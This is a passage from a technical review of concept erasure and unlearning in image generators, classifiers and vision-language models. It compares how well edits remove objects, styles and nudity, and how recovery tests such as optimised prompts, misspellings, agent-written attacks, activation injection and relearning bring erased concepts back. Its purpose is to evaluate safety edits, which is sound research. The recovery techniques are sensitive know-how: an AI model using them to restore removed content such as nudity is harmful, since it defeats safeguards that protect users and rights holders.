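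Avoidance is a form of suppression. Destruction is closer to removal, but the evidence for it is only that a particular set of tests failed to bring the object back. Lu and colleagues also tried adding extra noise at each step, so that the model explored more possible pictures, and kept the best of 24 attempts according to CLIP. In individual cases, this recovered a church from models edited with gradient ascent and STEREO when optimised inputs had failed, although the average accuracy was only 2.7% and 1.1%, respectively.

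Avoidance can fail without any deliberate search. Stable Diffusion uses a sampler to turn its predictions into a picture, and some samplers routinely add a little random noise at each step. With an ordinary sampler of this kind, UCE's accuracy on erased concepts was 16.9%, compared with 21.9% with the extra noise. Li and colleagues report that optimising only the starting noise, with the prompt unchanged, can also bring back an erased parachute.

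### Filling in a hidden part

In inpainting, a model fills a gap in an existing picture. Lu and colleagues covered the centre of a picture of the erased object with a white square and had each edited model complete it. If the edit had removed the object from the model, the model should fill the gap with something else.

Accuracy is 69.1% for UCE and 61.7% for gradient ascent, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model. These figures may overstate how well the edited models can still draw the erased objects, because the classifier judges the whole picture and the square, at 225 pixels a side in a 512-pixel image, hides only 19% of it. A church with its middle hidden, for example, still has a visible roof and steeple. Gradient ascent could hardly draw the objects in any other test, so its high score here suggests that the classifier mostly recognises the part that the model did not draw. Scoring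 the pictures with the square left blank would show how much that part contributes to the accuracies.

Lu and colleagues avoid this problem in a second measure, which uses CLIP to compare only the filled area with the object's name. The similarity is 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for Task Vector, 24.8 for gradient ascent and 22.7 for STEREO. This order mostly matches the other tests, except that ESD-u scores 23.9, below gradient ascent. But CLIP similarity is only a rough measure of whether an object is present. Under plain prompts, gradient ascent has a higher similarity than UCE (24.3 against 22.4), even though the classifier finds the erased objects less often in its images. The clearest inpainting result comes from looking at the images, where Task Vector still filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* despite resisting most of the other tests.

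### Descriptions, synonyms and subtypes

An optimised vector may not match anything a user would type. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested ordinary language instead in *EMMA*. They erased each of the 79 COCO categories other than "person" and used ChatGPT to write synonyms and descriptions that avoid the object's name. One description for "dog" mentions a loyal companion that wags its tail and is eager for a walk.

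The first three numeric columns give the percentage of pictures that still showed the erased object, which is 100 minus the benchmark's score. The last two give the percentage in which the model correctly drew a different object. MACE combines a closed-form edit with light fine-tuning.

| Model | Object's name | Synonym | Long description | Random other object | Similar object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
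| Unedited | 94.3 | 59.1 | 76.8 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| UCE | 17.4 | 19.9 | 26.2 | 93.4 | 86.0 |
| ESD | 10.3 | 17.9 | 38.3 | 87.8 | 74.6 |
| MACE | 1.4 | 9.5 | 29.5 | 91.6 | 79.4 |

MACE nearly eliminates the object when the prompt names it, but three in ten pictures still show it when the prompt describes it instead. The unedited model also succeeds less often with descriptions, so the gap is even larger relative to that baseline. MACE leaves about 1.5% of the original success rate for names and 38% for long descriptions. UCE is worse than MACE on names but slightly better on descriptions, so a ranking based on names alone would be misleading. Two other methods in the comparison, CA and FMN, barely erase objects even when the prompt names them.

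COCO limits this benchmark too, since it supplies both the objects and the classifier's training data. But each erasure is a new edit for a named object, as in ProjectAway, so a developer could run the same procedure on an object outside COCO, such as "violin". Lu and colleagues' results give no sign that less common objects are harder to erase by name. UCE left 4.4% of their objects recognisable, compared with 17.4% of the COCO objects, though the two studies used different settings and classifiers.

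*Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) also tested synonyms, replacing "airplane" with "jet", "aircraft" and "plane", and found that ESD and MACE generalised less well across them than its own method. A spelling mistake can also undo an erasure. Fan, Jiang and colleagues made a generator ignore the word "soccer" by setting the attention to it to zero, but it drew the game again when they wrote "soccerrs".

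Erasures carry over less well from a broad term to the narrower terms it covers. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, sorted the same 79 COCO objects into 11 groups, such as vehicles and food, and combined each object with sizes, colours and materials. When they erased "vehicle" and asked for particular vehicles, a vehicle still appeared in 92 to 95% of pictures from six methods, compared with 96% from the unedited model. In seven of the 11 groups, the figure stayed above 80% for every method. Erasure worked better on kitchen objects, which still appeared in 59 to 66% of pictures.

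A developer could not erase every car and bicycle by erasing "vehicle", though it is debatable whether that edit should cover them. The formula for UCE suggests that this is because the edit affects "car" only as far as its vector overlaps with the one for "vehicle", and nothing in the edit represents the fact that a car is a vehicle.

Adding an adjective to a prompt can also make a model draw an erased object. After Saha and colleagues erased an object, between 23% and 34% of prompts for it, alone or combined with adjectives, still produced it, as classified by CLIP. In one example, every method stopped the model from drawing a bird for "a bird" but not for "a red bird". Erasing an object's 63 combinations one after another worked better than erasing them all at once. However, those combinations cover only three sizes, three colours and three materials, a small part of what people might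 ask for.

### Tests written by language-model agents

Fixed lists of prompts share this weakness, because they contain only the wordings their writers thought of. In July 2026, Xue, Chen and colleagues published *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, which describes STACE, a system that devises its own tests. One agent proposes a way to elicit the erased concept, another criticises the proposal, and a third writes code to run the test. The results inform the next round. The system ran ten tests for each concept, with ten pictures per test.

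The table gives the percentage of pictures that showed the concept after 200 rounds of ESD training. The second column of figures comes from prompts that GPT-5 wrote without this process, and the third comes from tests based on Lu and colleagues' methods.

| Erased concept | STACE | GPT-5 prompts | Lu and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 80 | 56 | 91 |
| Bird | 92 | 8 | 74 |
| Dog | 60 | 52 | 87 |
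| Andy Warhol | 40 | 1 | 25 |
| Pablo Picasso | 25 | 0 | 14 |
| Van Gogh | 90 | 0 | 57 |

The agents beat simple prompting on every concept, but they beat the existing tests mainly on styles. For airplanes and dogs, the existing tests brought the erased object back more often than the agents did. Xue and colleagues used a vision-language model to judge most concepts. It may have counted too many images as showing the erased concept, which would inflate all three columns, particularly for styles because they are loosely defined.

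They also compared methods by the share of tests in which at least one of ten pictures showed the erased concept, averaged over ten concepts, some of which were neither objects nor styles. The share was 68% for ESD, 57% for UCE and 34% for MACE. Training ESD for 500 rounds instead of 200 reduced its share to 39%. Some of that reduction may reflect failures in the agents' code, since fewer tests ran successfully on the models trained longer.

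### Damage to neighbouring concepts

An erasure could pass all these tests by making the model unable to draw anything resembling the target. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) tested erasures of "cat" for both incomplete removal and damage to other concepts. The first four columns of figures should fall to zero, and the last three should not change. All figures are percentages, as judged by CLIP.

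| Model | Cat | Kitten | Tabby | British Shorthair | Lynx | Tiger | Panther |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100 | 100 | 99 | 90 | 94 | 100 | 84 |
| ESD | 14 | 29 | 38 | 47 | 75 | 94 | 42 |
| UCE | 47 | 73 | 56 | 64 | 69 | 90 | 68 |
| Receler | 5 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 12 | 27 | 15 |

Receler, which adds small trained modules after the cross-attention layers, erased kittens and tabbies almost completely, but also erased most lynxes, tigers and panthers. UCE kept most of the big cats and most of the kittens. ESD had both problems, leaving 47% of British Shorthairs and erasing half the panthers. None of the three affected houses or hot air balloons, so testing only unrelated objects would have missed the damage to big cats.

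This is the problem with "puppy" and "wolf" in the two-number example. A single adjustment that depends on closeness to "cat" cannot treat kittens and lynxes differently if both are equally close. A more thorough erasure then has to cover a wider region around the word. One concept is too few to show how often this happens, but Wei and colleagues' averages over 79 objects fit this pattern. UCE lowered success by one point on random objects and 8.5 points on similar objects, while ESD lowered it by 6.6 and 19.9 points.

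Saha and colleagues found more damage than Wei and colleagues did. Accuracy on everything outside the erased set fell from 92% to 67% with UCE and to between 53% and 58% with the other five methods. The drop was largest for concepts close to the target. Saha and colleagues' prompts combine objects with up to three attributes, and such prompts may be easier to disrupt than Wei and colleagues' plain requests for an object.

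Attributes can also end up on the wrong object. When a model with "bench" erased was asked for a wooden bench and a bird, it drew a wooden bird. For prompts like this, the unedited model gave the second object the first one's attribute in 35% of pictures. UCE raised that to 52%, and the other methods to between 57% and 61%.

Erasure damaged styles more than objects in Wei and colleagues' tests. UCE reduced the share of pictures in an erased style from 68% to 5% when the prompt named the style, but it also reduced success on random other styles from 68% to 40%, and on similar ones from 69% to 30%. MACE did much less damage, with success at 62% on random other styles and 58% on similar ones. Prompts that describe a style are a weak test of whether an erased style can still appear, because even the unedited model produced the right style from a long description only 11% of the time.

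### Newer generators

Most of this evidence comes from old models. Of the 22 earlier erasure methods that Li and colleagues list, 19 have versions for the first generation of Stable Diffusion, but only 6 have versions for Stable Diffusion 3 or Flux, which use a newer design.

UCE's formula does not transfer directly to that design. Fan, Jiang and colleagues point out that Flux has no separate cross-attention layers, because it processes words and image patches in the same attention layers. Its main text encoder also represents whole sentences more than individual words, which makes it harder to find and protect a word's neighbours. Fan, Jiang and colleagues found that adaptations of UCE and ESD to Flux left parts of the target concept behind.

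Unlike diffusion models, Janus-Pro builds a picture one patch at a time, much as a language model writes text. *EAR* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied ESD to it, but the pictures deteriorated badly, and erasing one word did not affect a synonym. The paper's own method, which trains on many phrasings and groups neighbouring patches, removed its targets in 79% of cases on average.

Erasure can be more thorough on a newer model. After the same 200 rounds of ESD, Xue and colleagues' agents succeeded in 32.5% of their tests on SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, which is less than half their success rate on the 2022 model.

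## When an erased concept is recovered, was it still in the model?

A recovery test can succeed either because the model kept the concept or because the test taught it again. Suppose researchers erase "dog" from a classifier, train a new final layer on labelled photographs of dogs, and find that the classifier recognises dogs again. The network may have kept its dog features, but the same training would also work to some extent on a network that had never seen a dog, because other animals also have fur, ears and legs. The recovery is evidence that the erasure left something behind only if the erased network recognises dogs better than that other network does after the same training.

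By this measure, some methods for making classifiers forget a class clearly leave much of what the classifier learned about it in place. The evidence for image and video generators is harder to interpret, because researchers rarely have a comparable generator that never learned the concept. The table lists the main tests, roughly in order of how much outside information they introduce.

| Test | What the researcher adds | Comparison that shows how much the test supplied |
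|---|---|---|
| Probe on frozen representations | A small classifier trained on labelled examples | The same probe on a network that never learned the concept |
| Optimised input | A text vector fitted to pictures or videos of the concept | The same fitting for an object the model cannot have seen |
| Injected activation | Values taken from the original model | Random directions, and directions for other concepts |
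| Retraining | New weights, usually fitted to examples | The same training on a network that never learned the concept |

### Probes on forgotten classes

Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen some of its training data. If that data is every image of one class, researchers can compare the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the class. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with ResNet classifiers in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*. They trained a linear probe on each network's last-layer representations, using images of every class, and measured the probe's accuracy on images from the forgotten classes.

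| Network | CIFAR-10, one class: own output | CIFAR-10, one class: probe | CIFAR-100, one class: probe | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 75.0 | 66.1 |
| Retrained without the class | 0.0 | 77.4 | 85.2 | 30.4 |
| Random Label | 0.0 | 92.5 | 79.0 | 57.8 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 92.6 | 77.8 | 56.5 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 | 72.4 | 56.9 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 67.1 | 67.2 | 54.7 |

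Random Label trains the network on the images to be forgotten, but with wrong labels. SalUn does the same but changes only the weights that matter most for those images. SCRUB pushes the network's outputs away from the original network's on the forgotten class and keeps them close to the original's elsewhere. NegGrad+ uses gradient ascent on the forgotten images and ordinary training on the rest.

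The probe scored 92.5% on the erased class after the network's own output had fallen to zero, but it also scored 77.4% on a network retrained from scratch without that class. Only the difference of about 15 points is evidence that anything was left over. The probe scored lower on networks unlearned with SCRUB and NegGrad+ than on the retrained network, and on CIFAR-100 this was true of all four methods. When 20 classes of Tiny-ImageNet were erased, however, it scored at least 24 points higher on every unlearned network than on the retrained one, perhaps because telling 20 unfamiliar classes apart takes finer features than the remaining classes provide.

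The retrained network also provides a baseline for other results. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) found that probes recovered a forgotten CIFAR-10 class with 74.7% and 70.2% accuracy after two unlearning methods that had reduced the output to zero. Both figures are below the 77.4% that Gao and colleagues measured in a network of the same type that was never trained on the class, although the two papers may have trained their probes differently. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) makes the general point that visual representations naturally separate classes, so a probe's accuracy means little until the researcher corrects for that.

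The answer can also depend on the type of probe. Gao and colleagues tried a simpler one that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average representation. On CIFAR-10 it separated the networks more sharply, with an accuracy of 47.1% for the retrained network, 80.3% for Random Label and 93.7% for SalUn. On the 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes the large gap disappeared, and accuracy was 44.3% for the retrained network, 42.7% for Random Label and 39.7% for SalUn. There, the unlearned networks kept information that a trained classifier could use, but their forgotten classes were no more tightly grouped than in a network that had never seen them.

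Gao and colleagues attribute the zero outputs to a mismatch between the features and the final layer. Unlearning turns the final layer's weights for the forgotten class away from that class's average representation, but leaves that representation mostly unchanged. When they let Random Label change only the final layer, keeping all the features below it the same, CIFAR-10 accuracy still fell to zero on the forgotten class and was 93.4% on the others.

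They also show that a network can end up with less information about a class than one that never saw it. Their remedy ties each class's final-layer weights to its average representation, so that unlearning cannot succeed by changing those weights alone. Combined with UNSIR, an unlearning method that uses artificial noise, it reduced the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 31.2%, compared with 77.4% for the network retrained without the class. Accuracy on the other classes was about two points lower than in the original network, and the unlearned network itself still classified the forgotten class correctly 12.9% of the time.

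### Inputs fitted to the missing concept

Retraining a large generator without dogs is usually too expensive, so researchers need another way to argue that a recovered concept came from the model. In *PROBE*, a study of text-to-video models, Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026) base this argument on keeping the weights fixed. They generated about 20 videos of each object with the unerased model, then adjusted five artificial word vectors to help the erased model reconstruct those videos from noise as closely as possible. The objective also compares the model's estimate of the finished video with the reference video. Without this comparison, vectors meant to recover a dog might instead recover grass and leads, which often appear with dogs.

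The table gives results for CogVideoX-2B. The object figures are average classification accuracies for ten objects, and the nudity figures are detection rates, all in per cent.

| Erasure | What it changes | Objects, erased | Objects, after PROBE | Nudity, erased | Nudity, after PROBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 56.2 | – | 56.1 | – |
| NegPrompt | The text input | 25.0 | 35.0 | 42.8 | 56.2 |
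| SAFREE | Activations during generation | 14.5 | 19.5 | 35.2 | 56.2 |
| T2VUnlearning | The weights | 7.4 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 28.9 |

Xie and colleagues argue that anything recovered with frozen weights must already have been in those weights. This is certainly true for NegPrompt and SAFREE, but we knew it before the test because neither method changes the weights. We can learn something new from testing T2VUnlearning, which does change them. Its average for objects rose by only three points, and chainsaws and garbage trucks stayed at zero. Nudity came back more strongly in two of the three video models, rising from 18.6% to 31.3% in Wan2.2-5B, but barely changed in CogVideoX-5B (11.1% to 12.4%).

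Even for T2VUnlearning, recovering a concept with the weights frozen does not show that the concept was still in the model, because a fitted vector can carry a concept that the model lacked. PROBE fits its vectors to videos of the target and normally starts the search from the target's own word vector. It adapts textual inversion, which people ordinarily use to add subjects to a generator. A user fits a vector to a few pictures of, say, a handmade toy, and the model can then draw the toy in new scenes, although the toy was never in the training data and no weight has changed.

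The vector used to recover an erased concept is far too small to store a video, so the model must still be able to draw the object's visual features. But a golf ball is a small, white, dimpled sphere, and a model that had lost the concept of a golf ball might still draw small, white, dimpled spheres when given the right input. Recovery therefore shows that the model can still produce the object, which is what someone worried about misuse needs to know, but not whether the weights held the object as a concept or only its separate features.

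PROBE compares the original model, the erased model and the erased model with the fitted vectors. A useful fourth condition would be to fit vectors for an object the model cannot have seen, such as the handmade toy. If fitted vectors produced the toy as easily as an erased garbage truck, recovering the truck would be no evidence that the model had kept the concept.

Xie and colleagues also found that vectors fitted to the T2VUnlearning model worked on other erasures. With NegPrompt, the vectors raised the nudity rate from 42.8% to 60.0%, higher than the unerased model's 56.1%. The researchers interpret this as a sign that different erasures leave the same residue. But we would see the same result if the vectors had become a very strong description of nudity that works on any version of the model.

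A failed search is equally hard to interpret. After T2VUnlearning erased Donald Trump's face from CogVideoX-5B, PROBE did not recover it, and the similarity score fell from 0.12 to about zero. Xie and colleagues treat this as nearly complete removal, but they had cautioned earlier that a failed recovery shows only that the erasure resists this kind of search.

### Activations taken from the original model

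Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, introduce SAE-Audit, which leaves the prompt and the weights alone and changes activations while the erased model draws. It brings in a direction computed from the original model. For "cat", it works as follows:

1. The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog in the same street. They keep the cases in which the original model draws a cat for the first prompt and not for the second, and the erased model draws no cat.
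2. They choose the three parts of the network, out of 38, where the original model responds most strongly to the change from dog to cat, and train a sparse autoencoder on the original model's activations at each.
3. They score every feature by how specific it was to cats in the original model and how much of that response the erasure took away.
4. They combine the ten best features at each place into a fixed direction, using the original model's values, and add it at every step and every position in the picture.
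5. They test the result on scenes that played no part in choosing the features or the strength.

If *μ<sub>N</sub>* and *μ<sub>E</sub>* are a feature's average cat-minus-dog difference in the original and the erased model, and *s* is the spread of that difference in the original, the score is in essence

$$V = \frac{|\mu_N|}{s}\,(1-R), \qquad R = \frac{\mu_E}{\mu_N}\ \text{(limited to between 0 and 1)}$$

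If a feature has a difference of 4 and a spread of 2 in the original model, and the difference falls to 1 after erasure, then *R* = 0.25 and the score is 1.5. If the difference had stayed at 4, the score would be zero.

For comparison, Shi and colleagues moved the same values to randomly chosen features. They tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 13 concepts, and the table shows four of them. Each cell gives the percentage of test pictures in which a detector found the concept, first with the chosen features and then with random ones.

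| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 76 / 0 | 62 / 0 |
| Bicycle | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Truck | 96 / 4 | 79 / 8 | 62 / 0 | 34 / 0 |
| Fire hydrant | 69 / 0 | 18 / 0 | 92 / 4 | 56 / 0 |
| Monet | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Seurat | 94 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 78 / 0 | 91 / 0 |
| Pikachu | 9 / 3 | 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| Nudity | 71 / 6 | 48 / 0 | 59 / 5 | 77 / 0 |

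Across all six methods, 67 combinations of concept and method had enough usable pictures. Shi and colleagues count a concept as recovered if the chosen features beat the random ones by at least 20 points and the difference is statistically significant. Concepts met both criteria in 26 of 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but in only 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted characters or logos.

These figures are probably too high. Shi and colleagues ran the whole audit under each of two rules for deciding where in the network to intervene, and their main table reports the better result for each combination. One rule recovered 22 of the 67 combinations and the other recovered 37, but choosing the better result on the same test scenes gives 40. They also used some test results when designing the method, and they call the whole set exploratory.

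The detector also accepts some poor pictures. The perfect scores for bicycles come from images filled from edge to edge with repeated bicycle frames. The prompts asked for a person with a bicycle, but under the rule that gave those scores, only 1% of the pictures showed a person.

A new test gives a more reliable figure for how often cats are recovered after UCE. Shi and colleagues rebuilt the audit from public weights, fixed every setting, and generated 48 pictures of new scenes. The detector found a cat in seven (15%) with the chosen features and in none with random ones. The figure in the main table is 76%, and part of the gap arises because the earlier test included only scenes where the original model had drawn a detectable cat. In the new test, the original model did so in only 21 of the 48 scenes, so the chosen features recovered about a third as many cats as it drew.

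Three human raters recognised cats more often than the detector did. They saw a cat in 12 of 20 pictures made with the chosen features and in 2 of 20 made with random ones. In 10 of the 12, the rest of the scene also matched the prompt. A small test on a newer generator, FLUX.1-schnell, was much less convincing. An erased dog breed appeared in 11 of 48 pictures made with the direction for that breed, in 8 made with random features, and in 6 made by the erased model with no intervention.

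### What an injected direction proves

The random features rule out the explanation that any disturbance of the same size brings cats back. They do not show that the cat came from the erased model, because the chosen direction comes from a model that could draw cats. Shi and colleagues list three explanations that their results leave open. The erased model may still produce a weakened cat signal, which the direction strengthens. The edit may have blocked the route from the word "cat" to the picture, and the direction may enter after the blocked point. Or the rest of the network may build a cat from the information in the direction.

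The second explanation fits the way most of the edits work. Five of the six methods changed only the cross-attention weights, through which words affect the picture, and left unchanged the weights that turn cat-like activations into a picture of a cat. The sixth, ESD-u, changed only other weights. After ESD-u, recovery mostly failed for cats and fire hydrants but succeeded for bicycles and trucks, so the location of the edit does not fully explain which concepts can be recovered.

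Shi and colleagues tested how much the direction itself contributes to the cat by applying an early version of it to the erased model with prompts for other objects. When the prompt asked for a dog, a cat appeared in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 3 of 40 with random features, and the dog remained in only half. When the prompt asked for a truck, the direction added a cat to 5 of 40 pictures. The erased model can evidently still draw a cat when given the right activations, even if the prompt asks for something else. Whether that counts as having kept the concept depends on whether "the concept" means the ability to draw a cat or the link from the word to that ability.

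A researcher could rule out the third explanation by injecting the same direction into a model that had never learned cats. This is difficult because a direction from one network has no meaning in another trained separately. The nearest substitute is to inject directions for other concepts, which recovered the target in only about 4% of pictures on average. This shows that the content of the direction matters, but we would expect that whether the model retained the concept of a cat or the direction supplied it.

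A different result in the same paper is better evidence that something remained. Shi and colleagues also ran Lu and colleagues' noise search, which keeps the best of 24 attempts. Extra noise contains no information about cats, yet the search recovered the erased concept in 39% of test pictures on average. For cats, it recovered the concept in every picture after ESD-x but in only 8% after UCE. The true rates may be lower, because 24 attempts per picture gave the detector more chances to make a mistake.

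Attacks with more access to the concept usually recovered more. Fitting a new word vector to 25 pictures worked in 66% of cases on average, compared with 21% for SAE-Audit's direction under the first of its two rules. This pattern would be expected if the pictures supply part of the concept, but a longer search would also find more of whatever remained in the model.

Shi and colleagues conclude that a failed recovery is "never a certificate that the concept is gone", and the Monet results show why. SAE-Audit's features did not bring the style back after any of the six erasures, and neither did a fitted word vector or an optimised prompt. But a cruder direction, the difference between the original model's average activations with and without Monet in the prompt, restored detectable Monet brushwork in 88% of pictures after ESD-u, though not the style's composition.

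### Steering a classifier back

Jang, Lee and colleagues tried a similar test on classifiers, where a network retrained without the class can serve as a control. In *Suppression or Deletion* (2026), they fine-tuned a vision transformer on ten classes, made it forget one with each of 12 methods, and restored about 20 to 40 sparse-autoencoder features that were specific to that class. For each feature they set

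$$\hat h = h_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{unlearned}})$$

where both values come from the same image and *α* = 10.

This method gives the unlearned network a great deal of information from the original model. It first runs each test image through the original model, then inserts that model's class-specific response into the unlearned network, whereas SAE-Audit uses one direction for every image. The strength setting then amplifies the response, so a feature with a value of 3 in the original network and 1 in the unlearned one has a restored value of 21.

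After Random Label made the network forget birds, steering at any of three layers raised its accuracy on birds from 0% to 100%. Most of the 12 methods showed high recovery at one or more layers, and Jang and colleagues conclude that those methods suppress classes instead of deleting them. But their control, a network they fine-tuned again from the same starting point without any birds, recovered almost as well, going from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%.

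Jang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining. The network was trained on ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of labelled photographs, before they fine-tuned it, so it probably already had good bird features. That is plausible, but the steering alone may have produced the answer. The control had learned to give its unused "bird" label a low score on the other nine kinds of image. Activations pushed far outside the usual range may not resemble any of those nine, which could leave "bird" with the highest score by default. Steering with random features, or with features for a class absent from all the network's training data, would help to separate these explanations.

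One method, EU-K, which resets some of the network's layers, showed no recovery, and Jang and colleagues call this effective deletion. But if the reset layers come after the point of injection, the class may still be readable at that point, and the reset layers may just be unable to turn it into a label. A probe there would show whether the information was gone.

### Relearning

Retraining on examples of the forgotten class adds the most new information to the model. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, point out that retraining can create a new region for the class even if little of the old one remains. They therefore designed a test that uses only the unlearned network and the identity of the forgotten class, without any images.

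The researchers drew random vectors in the network's last-layer representation space and checked how its final layer classified them. Vectors that it confidently assigned to a remaining class kept that label. The least confident ones got the forgotten class's label, and the researchers retrained the final layer on both groups. They also ran the attack from *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025), which averages the representations of a few real images, here five, and uses the average to rebuild the forgotten class's weights in the final layer. The table gives a ResNet-18's average accuracy (%) on forgotten classes after each kind of relearning.

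| Network | No images, CIFAR-10 | No images, CIFAR-100 | No images, TinyImageNet | Five images, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 32.7 | 46.7 | 39.4 | 4.2 |
| Bad Teacher | 96.2 | 97.1 | 44.2 | 86.2 |
| DELETE | 95.2 | 61.4 | 33.8 | 48.4 |
| Random Label | 71.6 | 81.9 | 49.6 | 59.2 |
| SalUn | 80.9 | 35.7 | 22.8 | 57.8 |
| SCRUB | 33.2 | 75.0 | 35.8 | 59.2 |

A network can learn to recognise a class it has never seen, from no examples, probably because the low-confidence vectors teach the final layer to give the forgotten label to anything unfamiliar. The test images all belong to the original set of classes, so the forgotten class is the only unfamiliar one among them. The retrained network shows how much recovery this shortcut can produce, and only recovery above that level suggests that a model kept information about the class. On CIFAR-10, Bad Teacher,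 which trains the network to imitate an incompetent one on the forgotten images, exceeds that level by more than 60 points, and SCRUB matches it.

For each method, Dehghani and colleagues report the worst class's difference from the retrained network. On TinyImageNet this difference is positive for all ten methods, but each is the largest of ten differences, which will often be positive by chance. Eight of the ten methods recovered less on average than the retrained network did.

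The five-image attack gives almost the opposite result on TinyImageNet, with all ten methods between 37% and 86% and the retrained network at 4.2%. A test is more informative when it better separates a network that learned the class from one that did not, and a test that supplies less does not always do this better. The 4.2% may partly reflect how the attack sets the new weights, because Gao and colleagues found that images of an unseen class were already well grouped in a retrained network on the same dataset, though they used a larger ResNet.

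A stricter test uses no examples of the forgotten class. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) retrains only the final layer, on images from the remaining classes. Nothing in that training favours the forgotten class, so the expected accuracy on it is zero. A clear recovery would be hard to explain unless the network still held information about the class.

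### How fast a concept returns

Another approach is to measure how quickly a network relearns. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, provide some theory that explains why speed might be informative. Suppose that only the final layer changes. If *φ(x)* is the representation of image *x*, one training step on image *x<sub>i</sub>* changes the output for *x* by

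$$-\eta\,\big(\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x_i)\big)\,g_i$$

where *η* is the step size and *g<sub>i</sub>* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output for *x<sub>i</sub>*. Two networks can give identical answers before this step and different ones after it. If two dog photographs have a dot product of 1 in one network and 0 in another, training on the first photograph improves the answer for the second only in the first network. A network that still groups dogs together will therefore relearn them from very few examples.

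A network that has never seen a dog may also group dog photographs together, so relearning speed needs a baseline too. A natural test is to give the same few dog photographs and the same training to the erased network and to one that never learned dogs, then count the steps each needs to reach a given accuracy. If the erased network took 20 steps and the other took 200, we could conclude that the erased network had kept much of what it learned about dogs. If they took 180 and 200, most of the recovery would be ordinary learning. Where no such second network exists, the erased network could learn a new, equally difficult object for comparison. None of the studies above reports such a comparison for an erased object. Gao and colleagues doubt that relearning time is a useful measure, because performance on forgotten data comes back easily.

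Dolgova and colleagues also show that the retrained network is an imperfect standard for judging unlearning. In a small mathematical model, they prove that deleting a tiny fraction of the data can make the retrained network learn a feature that the original never had. An unlearned network can therefore differ from a retrained one for reasons unrelated to the forgotten data.

One such reason is that unlearning can damage the network's features in general. In their main experiment, the researchers used eight unlearning methods to remove the influence of 20% of CIFAR-100's training images from a small vision transformer. They then trained a new final layer to recognise flowers from a different dataset. Accuracy was 90.3% with the retrained network's features and 89.7% with the original's, but between 75.5% and 85.6% after seven of the eight methods. A network with worse features overall will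 also score poorly on the forgotten class, so researchers need to test unrelated classes before treating a low recovery score as evidence of removal.

### CLIP and vision-language models

Evidence of this kind is scarce for CLIP. *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) made CLIP and a related model forget concepts, then trained linear probes on the image vectors. The probes could still separate images of the forgotten concept from other images, although the model no longer matched them with the right text. Gao and colleagues found a similar mismatch in classifiers, where the final layer has the role that text vectors have in CLIP. The same objection applies here, because an image encoder that had never learned the concept might also separate those images.

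Nobody seems to have published a recovery test of an edit that erases objects from a vision-language model, though one may exist in the wider unlearning literature. Some of these tests would be pointless for ProjectAway because it doesn't change the weights, so fitting an input or retraining the unedited network could only confirm that the model can still recognise dogs. The useful test would be to train a new probe on the edited image tokens, as suggested earlier, with photographs that never contained the object as the baseline.

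## What experiment would separate general removal from narrow suppression?

Researchers could test both questions in one study by choosing an edit's settings on some object categories, testing the edit on others, and asking the edited model about each object in several ways. The design proposed below combines parts that researchers have already tried separately.

The study would apply ProjectAway to a recent open VLM such as Qwen3-VL-8B, which Lee and colleagues have edited with DARE. ProjectAway suits this purpose because it can target any object that has a name and edits only the image tokens. If the image comes before the question, the edited tokens are therefore the same whatever the researchers ask.

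Jiang and colleagues rejected any settings that removed real objects, so the settings they kept cannot show whether the method can remove a concept. Researchers should therefore tune the edit twice, once to correct hallucinations, as before, and once to remove a named object from the caption even when it is in plain view, while keeping the other pictured objects in the caption.

The second aim is realistic. In *SAUCE*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the next-to-last layer of LLaVA 1.5's vision encoder, found the features that responded most to a concept, and multiplied them by −0.5. They tested the edits on pictures of 20 kinds of object and 10 sports. The edited model left the concept out of 86.3% of its descriptions and answered "no" to 91.5% of yes/no questions about whether it was present, while still recognising 90.6% of similar concepts.

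One model is enough for a first study, because a second one would need its own tuning. When Li and colleagues moved their autoencoder to a larger LLaVA with the same vision encoder, the results barely changed. But in a version that takes higher-resolution images, the share of descriptions without the concept fell to 59.0%, and recognition of similar concepts fell to 51.8%.

### Splitting by category

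The researchers would tune the edit on 60 of the 80 COCO categories and test it on the other 20, rather than on new photographs of the same 80. The idea comes from zero-shot learning, in which a model has to recognise classes absent from its training. *Synthesized Classifiers for Zero-Shot Learning* (2016) points out that ordinary cross-validation doesn't imitate this task, because every fold contains the same classes, so it divides the classes between folds.

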